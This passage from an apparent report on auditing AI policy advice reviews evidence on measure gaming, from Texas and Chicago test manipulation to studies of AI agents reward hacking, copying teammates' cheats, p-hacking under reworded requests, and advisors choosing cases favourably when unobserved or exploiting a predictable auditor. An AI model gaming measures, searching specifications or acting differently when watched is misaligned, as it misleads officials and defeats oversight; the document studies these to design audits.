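Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, replied that better designs had since solved much of the problem. They pointed to research on class size, where a randomized trial in Tennessee had found that small classes raised test scores. A study in Israel also found this, using the cutoff of 40 pupils above which schools must split a grade into two classes.

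But when California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, scores rose less than officials had hoped. *Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Hardie, 2012) explains that the state had to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms at once. Many of the new teachers were inexperienced, and schools gave up rooms they had used for other things. The Tennessee trial's result was correct for Tennessee, which had enough teachers and space.

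Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, and Heckman and Urzúa (2010), in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, made the related objection that researchers often answer the question their method can handle instead of the one officials are asking. A comparison of judges, for example, measures the effect of release only on the few defendants about whom judges disagree, but a legislature considering ending cash bail needs to know about the other defendants too. Heckman and Urzúa favor models of how people make choices, which can predict the effects of new policies but need more assumptions.

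In his reply, *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2010) agreed that the "local average treatment effect" (LATE) such studies estimate is often not the effect officials most want to know. But he preferred a believable estimate for some people to a doubtful one for everyone. He thought researchers could extend the believable estimate to other people as a separate step, stating the extra assumptions openly.

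In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) criticized analysts who give officials a single number that depends on strong assumptions. He would rather they show how the range of possible effects narrows as they add assumptions, so officials can decide which assumptions to accept.

Which side is right depends partly on what the audit is for. If a school district is deciding whether to keep mentoring pupils near the cutoff, the local estimate is what it needs. But the critics' objection is serious if the district wants to extend mentoring to every pupil, and a range would then reflect the uncertainty better than the local figure.

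### When early results don't carry over

Even a large set of randomized trials can mislead officials about how well a program will work in the next place that adopts it. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomized trials of letters that compared households' energy use with their neighbors'. The company Opower ran the trials with utilities across the United States, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict energy savings at the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

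The early trials measured their own effects correctly, but their sites were unusual. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the program sooner, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. Adjusting for recorded differences between households did not remove the error in Allcott's predictions.

AI advice is likely to spread in a similar way, starting with the schools and cities most eager to use it. An advisor that chooses its own pilot sites could make the problem worse by picking the places where its plan will work best. A government planning to expand a program would learn more from testing it in a random sample of the places that might adopt it, including reluctant ones.

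### When the advisor adapts to the method

Agreement with past trials shows how a method performed when the people running a program had little reason to influence the comparison. Staff of the National Supported Work program, for example, did not choose trainees to make the program look good against the men in a national survey. But an advisor whose contract or training depends on a method's results has a reason to choose cases that will make its advice look good.

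People can learn to exploit a rule that researchers rely on. *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (Angrist, Lavy and colleagues, 2019) re-examined Israel's class-size rule using data from 2002 to 2011 and found signs that schools had manipulated enrollment near the cutoffs. Small classes also no longer appeared to raise scores. Manipulation probably doesn't explain that result, because it was the same when the researchers used pupils' birthdays to work out what enrollment should have been. An auditor may not have a similar independent record for checking whether manipulation affected a result.

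A small typical error offers little protection if the advisor can predict its direction. Suppose an auditor uses the best design in the review by Zurovac and colleagues, with biases that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose also that an advisor can foresee the bias for each of 20 groups of schools and recommends its plan to the group with the most favorable bias. The plan's measured effect will then average about 0.11 standard deviations, even if the plan does nothing. In the 73 schools, that would look like a fall in chronic absence of more than 3 percentage points, nearly as large as the real fall.

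A government could measure the bias again with the advisor in place by randomizing the advice in some districts, also estimating the effect there with the quasi-experimental method, and comparing the two results. The quasi-experimental estimate would have the same bias as in an ordinary audit only if its comparison group came from outside the trial and the advisor chose the candidates for treatment as it normally does. If the advisor could tell which districts were in the test, it could choose fairly there and keep picking favorable cases everywhere else.

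## When the advisor can influence the outcome measure

Randomizing the advice removes selection bias, but it doesn't help if following the advice changes how an adopter records the outcome. With any of the methods so far, including a trial, the auditor measures

measured effect = effect on the goal + effect on the gap between the record and the goal

If an advisor suggests marking late pupils as present, recorded attendance rises although nobody spends more time in class, and a randomized trial would show a gain. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from studies of people under pressure to raise test scores. Newer experiments have tested AI agents, but on programming and data analysis rather than policy advice.

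### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, Campbell argued that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more people will try to corrupt it. He added that the number will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Suppose police solve 20 of a town's 100 burglaries, and one prisoner then confesses to another 20. The clearance rate doubles, though the police have caught nobody new. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

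The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about central banks in 1975. As he recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he remarked, partly as a joke, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The economic shocks of 1973–74 had weakened many relationships that economists used for prediction, but the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the monetary measures central banks had chosen as targets.

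Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats: a measure can become a worse predictor once people try to improve it. Attendance, for example, predicts graduation partly because pupils who care about school attend more. If an advisor finds another way to get pupils to attend, attendance will predict graduation less well.

A recorded number can rise without progress toward the goal if people put their effort into whatever the measure covers, change who it covers, or alter the records. Auditors have to look for each separately, because a check that detects one can miss the others.

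### Scores that rose on only one test

In the 1990s Texas used a state test to rate schools and decide who could graduate. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on that test with results on a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. The gap between Black and white pupils shrank on the state test and grew slightly on the national test.

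Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade math, Texas pupils gained more on the national test than pupils elsewhere, but they gained even more on the state test.

Klein and colleagues could not establish why scores rose more on the state test than on the national one. They suspected that teachers were drilling pupils on the state test's style of question, since Texas published the questions every year and the next year's were very similar. The two tests may also have covered different skills. Pupils may not have tried as hard on the national test, but that would lower their scores on it every year and so should not reduce the gain.

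A smaller study added to the doubts. Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three tests besides the state test. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the others (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88), but a school's average on the state test had almost no relationship with its averages on the three (−0.07 to 0.21). The 20 schools were not representative of the state.

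*Accountability, inequality, and achievement* found a similar split in a large urban school district, where pressure from the federal No Child Left Behind Act was associated with higher math scores on the state test but lower ones on a separate test that didn't count toward schools' ratings. An advisor that writes lesson plans could produce the same pattern by concentrating on questions likely to appear on the test that counts.

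### Changing who counts

If 80 of 100 pupils would pass an exam and the school exempts 10 of those who would fail, its pass rate rises from 80% to 89%. Jailing more defendants reduces missed hearings in much the same way.

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, found signs of this in Texas high schools. The state rated schools by the share of tenth graders who passed its exams, but left out pupils in special education. The pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by 5 percentage points a year, so successive year groups in the same school faced different amounts of pressure. Deming and colleagues compared these groups.

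In schools close to the second-highest rating, pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam became 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly placed in special education in tenth grade, from a base of 2%. Schools at risk of the lowest rating didn't do this, probably because they were large and had too many struggling pupils to exempt. Their low-scoring pupils became 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass the math exam. The same rating system therefore led some schools to teach more and others to change which pupils were counted.

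### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' answers on Chicago's standardized tests. Their data covered more than 40,000 classroom-years between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs, one of which was a large gain that disappeared the next year:

fluctuation score = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

Here g₁ is the class's percentile rank for gains this year, written as a fraction, and g₂ is the same pupils' rank the following year. A class that ranks at the 95th percentile and then at the 10th scores 1.71, while one that falls from the 95th to the 60th, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, scores 1.06.

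The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers across many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs were only weakly related in most classrooms, but extreme fluctuations were far more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers than expected from the weak relationship elsewhere. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

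In 2002 the city let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how far scores had risen since spring 2001, in the test's own units.

| Classrooms | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheaters (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain (reading) | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
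| Chosen at random (reading or math) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The likely cheaters lost more than half of their gain within weeks, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs.

Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting teacher cheating is much better at avoiding false accusations than at finding moderate cheating. In simulations, it detected a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class less than 60% of the time, and one who corrected three answers for a quarter of the class only 4% of the time.

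Modest incentives were enough to increase cheating. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils met national reading norms, and it began holding back pupils with low scores. Cheating then rose sharply in low-scoring classrooms but not in the others, even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the study.

### Stand-ins for later outcomes

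A district that adopts a plan for ninth graders must wait years to learn how many graduate. Auditors therefore often use a stand-in, which is an early result that predicts the later one. Writing S for the stand-in, Y for the later outcome and D for whether a pupil got the policy, they assume that

P(Y | S, D = 1) = P(Y | S, D = 0)

If S is attendance and Y is graduation, pupils with the same attendance must be equally likely to graduate with or without the policy, which means the policy can affect graduation only through attendance.

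Suppose 90% of pupils with good attendance graduate, compared with 60% of the rest. An auditor would then expect 0.3 extra graduates for each additional pupil with good attendance. The table shows three possible plans for a school where half the pupils already attend well. All figures are per 100 pupils.

| Plan | Extra pupils with good attendance | Predicted extra graduates | True extra graduates |
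|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Bus passes | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Prizes for turning up | 10 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Tutoring helps pupils both attend and pass their courses, so attendance captures only part of its benefit. Prizes raise attendance but teach pupils little. An advisor that chooses the plan with the best attendance result will therefore choose prizes, which produce the fewest extra graduates. An auditor who looked back at all three plans would still conclude that attendance works as a stand-in for graduation, because the predicted and true averages are both 2 extra graduates.

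Graduation itself can be a misleading stand-in for pupils' later outcomes, as it was in Texas. In schools close to the second-highest rating, graduation among low-scoring pupils rose by about 1.3 percentage points, though the evidence for this is weak. The increase came from special-education diplomas, which did not require passing the exams. But these pupils became 1.8 points less likely to attend a four-year college, and at age 25 they earned $748 a year less. In schools trying to avoid the lowest rating, low-scoring pupils' graduation rose by 1 point and their later earnings rose by $298, so an auditor who saw only the graduation rates would have judged both groups of schools successful.

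Deming and colleagues attribute the losses largely to special education, where pupils may have taken easier courses. But if the loss fell only on the additional 2.4% of pupils who entered special education, each would have lost about $31,000 a year, which is hard to believe. Schools may have neglected other low-scoring pupils too, or the estimated loss may be too large.

### Warnings that change what happens

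A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an advisor warns a school that 100 pupils are likely to drop out, and 40 of them would do so if nobody saw the warning. If teachers respond with tutoring, perhaps only 25 drop out. If they expect less of these pupils and move them to easier courses, perhaps 55 do. An auditor who counted how many warnings came true would rate the advisor more highly in the second case, even though the warning led 15 more pupils to drop out. An advisor rewarded for accurate forecasts would gain from that harm.

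Retraining can reinforce the mistake. A model trained on the second school's records would learn that such pupils drop out 55% of the time and would issue its next warnings with more confidence.

The Wisconsin study found no sign that high-risk labels did this kind of damage. But it compared students on either side of a cutoff, so it would have missed any harm common to both groups.

Auditors can separate a warning's accuracy from its effect by having the advisor make predictions for every pupil and hiding a random share of them from teachers, much as risk scores were hidden from the judge in the Dane County trial. In the example, 40% of the pupils with hidden warnings would drop out, which shows how accurate the prediction was. The warning's effect is the difference between that rate and the 25% or 55% among pupils whose teachers saw the warning. Some pupils may miss out on help because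 their warnings are hidden.

### AI agents that exploit their measures

Language-model agents sometimes exploit a measure of success without being asked. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with a visible score to improve, then tested their work on hidden data. Two language-model judges found that in 57.1% of runs the agent had raised the visible score by a shortcut that would not work on new data. Telling agents to avoid such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

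The rate depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which used different tasks, it ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the measure in that benchmark, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, 76.1%. Finding no exploitation on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that there will be none on another.

More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple text-based environments, where they earned high scores on the visible reward but failed hidden safety goals. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns, did not correct this.

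AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking a rule. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Many agents cheated without a cheat to copy if their instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that every task was a programming problem and that most of the experiments began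 with a planted cheat.

These experiments don't show how often an AI system would give a school or city advice that games a measure. The agents could act on their scores directly and see the result quickly, whereas a policy advisor usually has to persuade officials and then wait months for an outcome. Officials can refuse such advice, although the cases in Texas and Chicago suggest that some would follow it. The experiments are more relevant to an advisor that can edit an adopter's records itself.

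They give auditors reason not to rely on an instruction to behave honestly. They also suggest that an advisor might copy past advice that only appeared to succeed, or might behave differently once it knows how an auditor will measure success. Auditors could test this by giving an advisor the same policy problem with and without a target and comparing its recommendations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a possible model. It puts agents under pressure to meet targets in 40 workplace scenarios, nearly half of them in health care. In one version of each scenario, the agent is ordered to achieve a result, and in the other it only learns that a lot depends on the result.

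### A measure the advisor never sees

A second measure is useful if it reflects the same goal and the advisor has no access to it. Suppose schools that follow the advice gain 10 points on the official test and 4 on a hidden one, while other schools gain 3 points and 2 points, respectively. The advice then appears to add 7 points on the official test but only 2 on the hidden one.

Doing slightly worse on hidden data is normal, and in *BAITBENCH* most of the runs that the judges considered honest did so. The runs that used a shortcut had a much larger gap. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, their error typically increased by about 1.0, compared with about 0.01 for the rest.

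The hidden measure loses its value if a ministry starts using it to choose advisors, because advisors then have a reason to find out what it contains and aim for it. New questions each year would help. In the national test that Klein and colleagues used, each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more material and is harder to prepare for narrowly.

A second test won't show whether exempting pupils raised the scores if the same pupils are left out of both tests. Klein and colleagues warn that even the small gains on the national test may be overstated for this reason. Auditors should therefore set the list of pupils before the advice begins and follow everyone on it. Deming and colleagues similarly counted each pupil under the first high school they attended, even if they later moved.

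### Checking records and following up later

To detect altered records, an auditor has to compare a sample of them with something the adopter and advisor can't edit, such as a supervised retest or an independent headcount. If 5% of classrooms have altered their records, a random check of 20 classrooms will miss all of them 36% of the time, and a check of 60 will do so about 5% of the time. The auditor can add classrooms that look suspicious, but should also include some with large, apparently honest gains. In Chicago, retesting such classrooms helped show that the method for flagging suspicious ones could tell good teaching from cheating.

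Later follow-up can show whether a stand-in still predicts the outcome it replaces. In the attendance example, 90% of pupils with good attendance graduated before the prizes. If prizes bring in 10 more such pupils per 100 but produce only 0.6 extra graduates, that share falls to 86%. The auditor could then see that good attendance no longer predicts graduation as well as it did, but too late to help the pupils who got prizes instead of tutoring.

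The earnings figures from Texas come from the eleventh year after pupils started ninth grade, and few districts could wait that long to decide about an advisor. But some false gains disappear sooner. Jacob and Levitt could use a drop in the following year's scores as a warning sign of cheating, because altering answers on one year's test doesn't raise pupils' scores on the next.

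## Who analyses the data, and how results can be selected

Even when nobody has altered the records, an analyst can usually study them in several defensible ways. Specification search means trying many of these analyses and reporting the one with the preferred result. People have always been able to do this, but AI systems that analyse data make it much easier. The evidence in this section comes from published research in economics and political science, and from experiments in which language models worked as analysts. The models in those experiments were not judging their own policy advice.

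### One significant result out of many

Suppose a school district wants to know whether an advisor's plan raised attendance. The analyst can count attendance in days or in lessons, keep or drop the weeks of a flu outbreak, and choose among five groups of comparison districts. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 analyses. If the plan did nothing, each has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result anyway. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

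1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

Only a significant gain would support an advisor's claim of success, and the chance of finding at least one is about 40%.

Analyses of the same pupils in the same year are not independent. If attendance happened to be good that year, most of the 20 estimates will be too high. The table shows the chance of at least one significant result when every pair of estimates has the same correlation and the errors are normally distributed.

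| Correlation between estimates | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 5% |

Choosing the highest of many estimates also exaggerates real effects. If the plan raises attendance by 1 point, each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and any two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 1.6 points.

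Analysts can select results without being dishonest, for example by checking a disappointing result for mistakes but accepting a welcome one without checking. Readers of the final report see one analysis, just as readers of a synthetic control study may see only one set of matching variables.

### Signs of selection in published research

The results of cutoff studies in political science journals bunched just past the threshold for statistical significance, a sign that researchers or journals had favored significant results. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) looked for such patterns in more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. The problem was worst in studies that use an instrument, as comparisons between judges do. Difference-in-differences studies came next, and randomized trials and cutoff studies showed less of it than either. The paper found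 no evidence that the problem differed in the top five journals, that requests for revision reduced it, or that it was shrinking over time.

The economists Kranz and Pütz objected in 2022 that rounding could distort the count. A paper that prints an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 appears to have a ratio of exactly 2, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, but the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 1 to 5. After they adjusted for this, the bunching in difference-in-differences studies became smaller at the 5% level and larger at the 10% level. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) replied that the difference-in-differences result was their "shakiest finding" and that their others had held up. The evidence of selective reporting is therefore firmer for studies that use instruments than for difference-in-differences studies.

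Political science journals seem to filter out null results in other kinds of study too. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% of papers highlighted significant ones. If null results are also filtered out of audits of AI advice, a ministry that reads the published audits will think the advice works better than it does, especially if the companies selling the advice decide which pilots to write up.

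Random assignment doesn't stop researchers from selecting which outcomes to report. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, pointed out in 2025 that a field experiment on police training had about 40 outcome variables. With that many outcomes, a program with no effect would produce two significant results by chance, on average. A reader therefore needs to know which outcomes the researchers chose beforehand, though the number of outcomes doesn't show that the police training failed.

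### Different answers from the same data

Many-analyst studies give many teams the same data and question to measure how much the results depend on the choice of analysis. In one of the best known, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions. A later reanalysis found that researchers' earlier opinions were associated with the statistical models they chose and the conclusions they reported.

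Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two AI coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5), which write and run their own analysis programs. Each agent did the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The table compares the agents with 20 of the human teams.

| Analysts | Estimates | No significant effect | Significantly negative | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
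| 20 human teams | 342 | 58.5% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 76.8% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 60.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% |

The agents used more than one method, although some researchers had feared they would all settle on a standard one, and their estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But someone who wanted to argue that immigration reduces support for social policy could still cite about a fifth of the estimates in any row of the table. Someone arguing the opposite could cite nearly as many from the human teams or Codex.

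Analysts who wrote a plan first still ran more analyses than it implied. The human teams ran 1.8 times as many as their registered plans implied, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many as its plans implied, an average of 53 per run. Extra analyses are useful as checks, but each one adds a result that somebody could choose to present as the main finding.

### How the wording of a request changes the answer

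Alizadeh and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling the agents to work as a researcher with anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. Explicitly telling them to look for findings that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported from 10% to 90%, even though Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The same instruction hardly affected Codex's conclusions.

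Claude Code did this mainly by leaving out its decision rule. Such a rule might have counted the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Without a rule, the agent could describe the same mixed numbers as support. An auditor who reran the code and checked every coefficient would have found nothing wrong. Writing the rule first and applying it mechanically protects against this because the agent can no longer choose the conclusion.

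In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how pressure for significant results affects the estimates themselves. They ran 640 sessions in which the two agents analyzed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarize the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests. When a request asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a request presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another, and their estimates were more exaggerated when the research design left more choices open.

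An agent's refusal to cheat is therefore weak evidence that its results are sound. The user in the last case might not even have meant to cheat, since reporting the range of plausible estimates is good practice. Producing that range becomes specification search when someone reports only the highest estimate.

Pressure can also make a real effect look doubtful. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of four invented studies, with instructions that ranged from neutral to extremely critical or extremely hopeful, and collected 480 responses. When asked to be as critical as possible about a genuine effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none when the request was neutral. A company that wanted to discredit a competitor's advice could get such a review without asking the model to say anything false.

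Hopeful instructions caused a less obvious mistake. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 responses misreported it, mostly by treating it as good evidence of no effect. The Markup read Wisconsin's dropout study the same way. When the summary showed that another factor explained the apparent effect, the model's conclusion stayed the same in all 120 responses, whatever the instructions. Another language model graded all the answers, so some of the errors may be grading mistakes.

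### Searching without being told to

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents carry out difference-in-differences analyses. In an open-ended simulation where every true effect was zero, Claude Sonnet reported a significant result 74% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test. In logs from elsewhere in the study, Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, but this did not prevent the false positives in the open-ended analyses.

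In the study's main task, two choices accounted for most of the significant results: which measure of employment to use, and whether to adjust for fixed differences between chains. Either choice could look reasonable in a final report. When two other AI models reviewed analyses from the study, they judged up to 99.5% methodologically sound. A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis can't tell how many other analyses the agent tried.

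Searching through different analyses does less damage in a randomized trial. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, built experiments with random assignment and no true effect. Eleven language models had ten rounds to change how they adjusted for people's earlier records, and received the estimated effect after each round. The table shows how often the reported result was significant across 2,640 experiments.

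| When the model chose its analysis | False positives |
|---|---|
| After seeing results from the full experiment | 11.1% |
| Before seeing any results | 7.5% |
| Before each new batch of results | 6.8% |

Ten independent analyses would have given a false positive 40% of the time. The actual figure was much lower, probably because random assignment had already made the two groups similar, so different adjustments barely changed the estimate. In difference-in-differences, by contrast, a new comparison group or outcome can change the estimate completely. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the gap between 11% and 74% doesn't measure the value of randomization.

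The last row of the table comes from a rule that He and colleagues call Lock Before Reveal. The experiment's cases arrive in batches. The model fixes its analysis before it sees a batch, and the result from that batch counts permanently. The model can then learn from the batch, but it can use the lesson only on later ones:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cases in the batch × estimate from the analysis fixed before that batch)

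N is the total number of cases. If batches of 100, 100 and 200 cases give effects of 3, 1 and 2 points, the estimate is (300 + 100 + 400) ÷ 400 = 2 points. The model can't reanalyze the second batch to get a better result.

Learning along the way narrowed the final estimates' margins of error by 13–17% on average, compared with making no adjustment. An auditor would need about a third to nearly a half more cases to get the same gain.

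A school district could use the same schedule by fixing its analysis of the spring term before the spring registers arrive. But He and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased requires random assignment with known probabilities. In a quasi-experiment, fixing the analysis in advance would stop the analyst from searching for a favourable result, but it would not correct the bias if the advisor had picked districts that were already improving.

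### A project that automates policy evaluation

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, in which AI agents find public data, analyse it and write complete papers on the effects of policies. The project publishes all the papers, along with intermediate versions and failures, so outsiders can see what the agents discarded, which is rarely possible with human research.

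In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) compared 981 of these papers with 41 human papers in the project's tournament, where a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, picks the better of two papers. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the human papers averaged 1,743 and the AI papers 1,263. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated paper is expected to win about 94% of matches. The comparison is demanding because the human papers came from top economics journals, which would not accept most policy audits either. The figures date from April 2026, and both the agents and the judge now have successors.

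AI papers did better on topics that economists had already written about a lot. Human papers showed no such pattern, although there were few of them. Zampa favours the explanation that the agents do better work on familiar topics, but the judge may simply find those topics more convincing. If Zampa is right, AI analysts would be least reliable on new kinds of policy, where a government has the least earlier research to check them against.

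The project's judge has instructions to reward credible methods even when the result is null, and to penalize failed placebo tests. This removes one reason to search for statistically significant results, but the judge can't detect a search that left no trace in the paper.

Reviews of the project's output have also relied on AI. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes one that examined whether the agents search for significant results. The reviewer used Claude Code to extract 651 of the papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. Because AI wrote, collected and reviewed the papers, a blind spot shared by those systems could have gone undetected at all three steps.

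### When the advisor also judges the advice

Boston already gets both its traffic-signal timings and a first measurement of their effect from Google. Officials may not notice the same conflict of interest if they ask a chatbot for a plan and, months later, ask the same chatbot whether the plan worked.

The most obvious problem is that a model may favor its own advice. Balani and Panda cite evidence that language models used as judges tend to prefer their own output, which is called self-enhancement bias. That evidence concerns answers to questions, so it doesn't show how strongly a model would defend its own policy advice. But the experiments with reworded requests suggest how the bias could work, because a model that leans toward "yes" could choose a favorable conclusion even when every estimate is correct.

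Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If two reviewers each miss one serious error in five, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss a given error 4% of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, with the same blind spots, they could both miss it up to 20% of the time. An advisor that wrongly treats a neighboring city as a fair comparison may recommend a plan partly on that basis, and an analyst built on the same model would then choose that city for the audit, without either intending to deceive anyone.

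An advisor could also exploit an analyst whose habits it can predict. In the immigration study, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logit, the usual alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. An advisor that knows which agent will do the audit can predict much of the analysis, and it doesn't need to be told that agent's habits if the agent is a copy of itself. It can then recommend its plan in places where that analysis will give a favourable result.

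Using an AI analyst from a different developer removes the direct financial interest and some of the shared mistakes. Others remain because developers train their models on much of the same text. The person who commissions the audit may also have an interest in the result, for example an official whose career depends on the plan. That official could run the same agent 20 times and report only the most favourable answer, so the auditor should keep the exact instructions, model version and output of every run, including unreported ones.

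### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means fixing and publishing the analysis before the outcomes are known. It protects against searching for a favorable analysis only if the analyst can't see the results first, which is hard to ensure when a language model does the measuring. Suppose an auditor uses one to read case notes and decide whether each family received useful help. The notes and the model already exist, so the auditor can try 50 wordings of the question, find one that makes the program look good, and then register it.

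Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and a list of eligible future models. The researcher then runs the procedure on the first eligible model released after registration, so the questions can't be tuned to that model in advance.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in scientific peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, models read food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, and the right answer was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 ways of setting up each task on 20 models and counted a setup as a successful manipulation if it missed the right answer by at least 3 percentage points in the chosen direction.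 The manipulation failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a final test that they had preregistered, six of seven manipulations failed on the new model.

Some of the failures in the diary task may be regression to the mean. The task used 100 pairs of days, and a setup counted as a manipulation if it picked the second day 53% of the time, although statistical significance required 59%. A setup that reached 53% by luck would often fall short on any new model. But the protection remained substantial in several stress tests.

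About a quarter of the manipulations carried over, presumably because the models had similar weaknesses. The method worked less well when all the eligible models came from one developer, although it still blocked at least half of the manipulations. Another reason to include several developers in an audit of AI advice is that the company selling the advice might also release the next model. The method protects only the measuring step, so an auditor who already has the attendance figures can still search through them, whichever model comes out next.

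### Running every reasonable analysis

Leamer complained in 1983 that readers saw one estimate and not the choices behind it. Showing every reasonable estimate took too much work then, but an AI analyst can now produce them all and check whether an earlier result holds up. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses in 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new result had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. Agents differ widely in accuracy. Across 54 papers, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right on average, compared with 62.1% for Codex, running GPT-5.3.

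An audit is much easier to check when the analysts publish their code, because an agent can then reproduce the results more exactly. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to recover 72 estimates from an earlier immigration paper. With the original code, both agents ran the analysis correctly every time. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the estimates exactly, partly because the paper didn't mention four decisions about whom to include and how to classify them.

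Analyses still seem to be better when people lead them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as a tool did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. Coding agents have improved quickly, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

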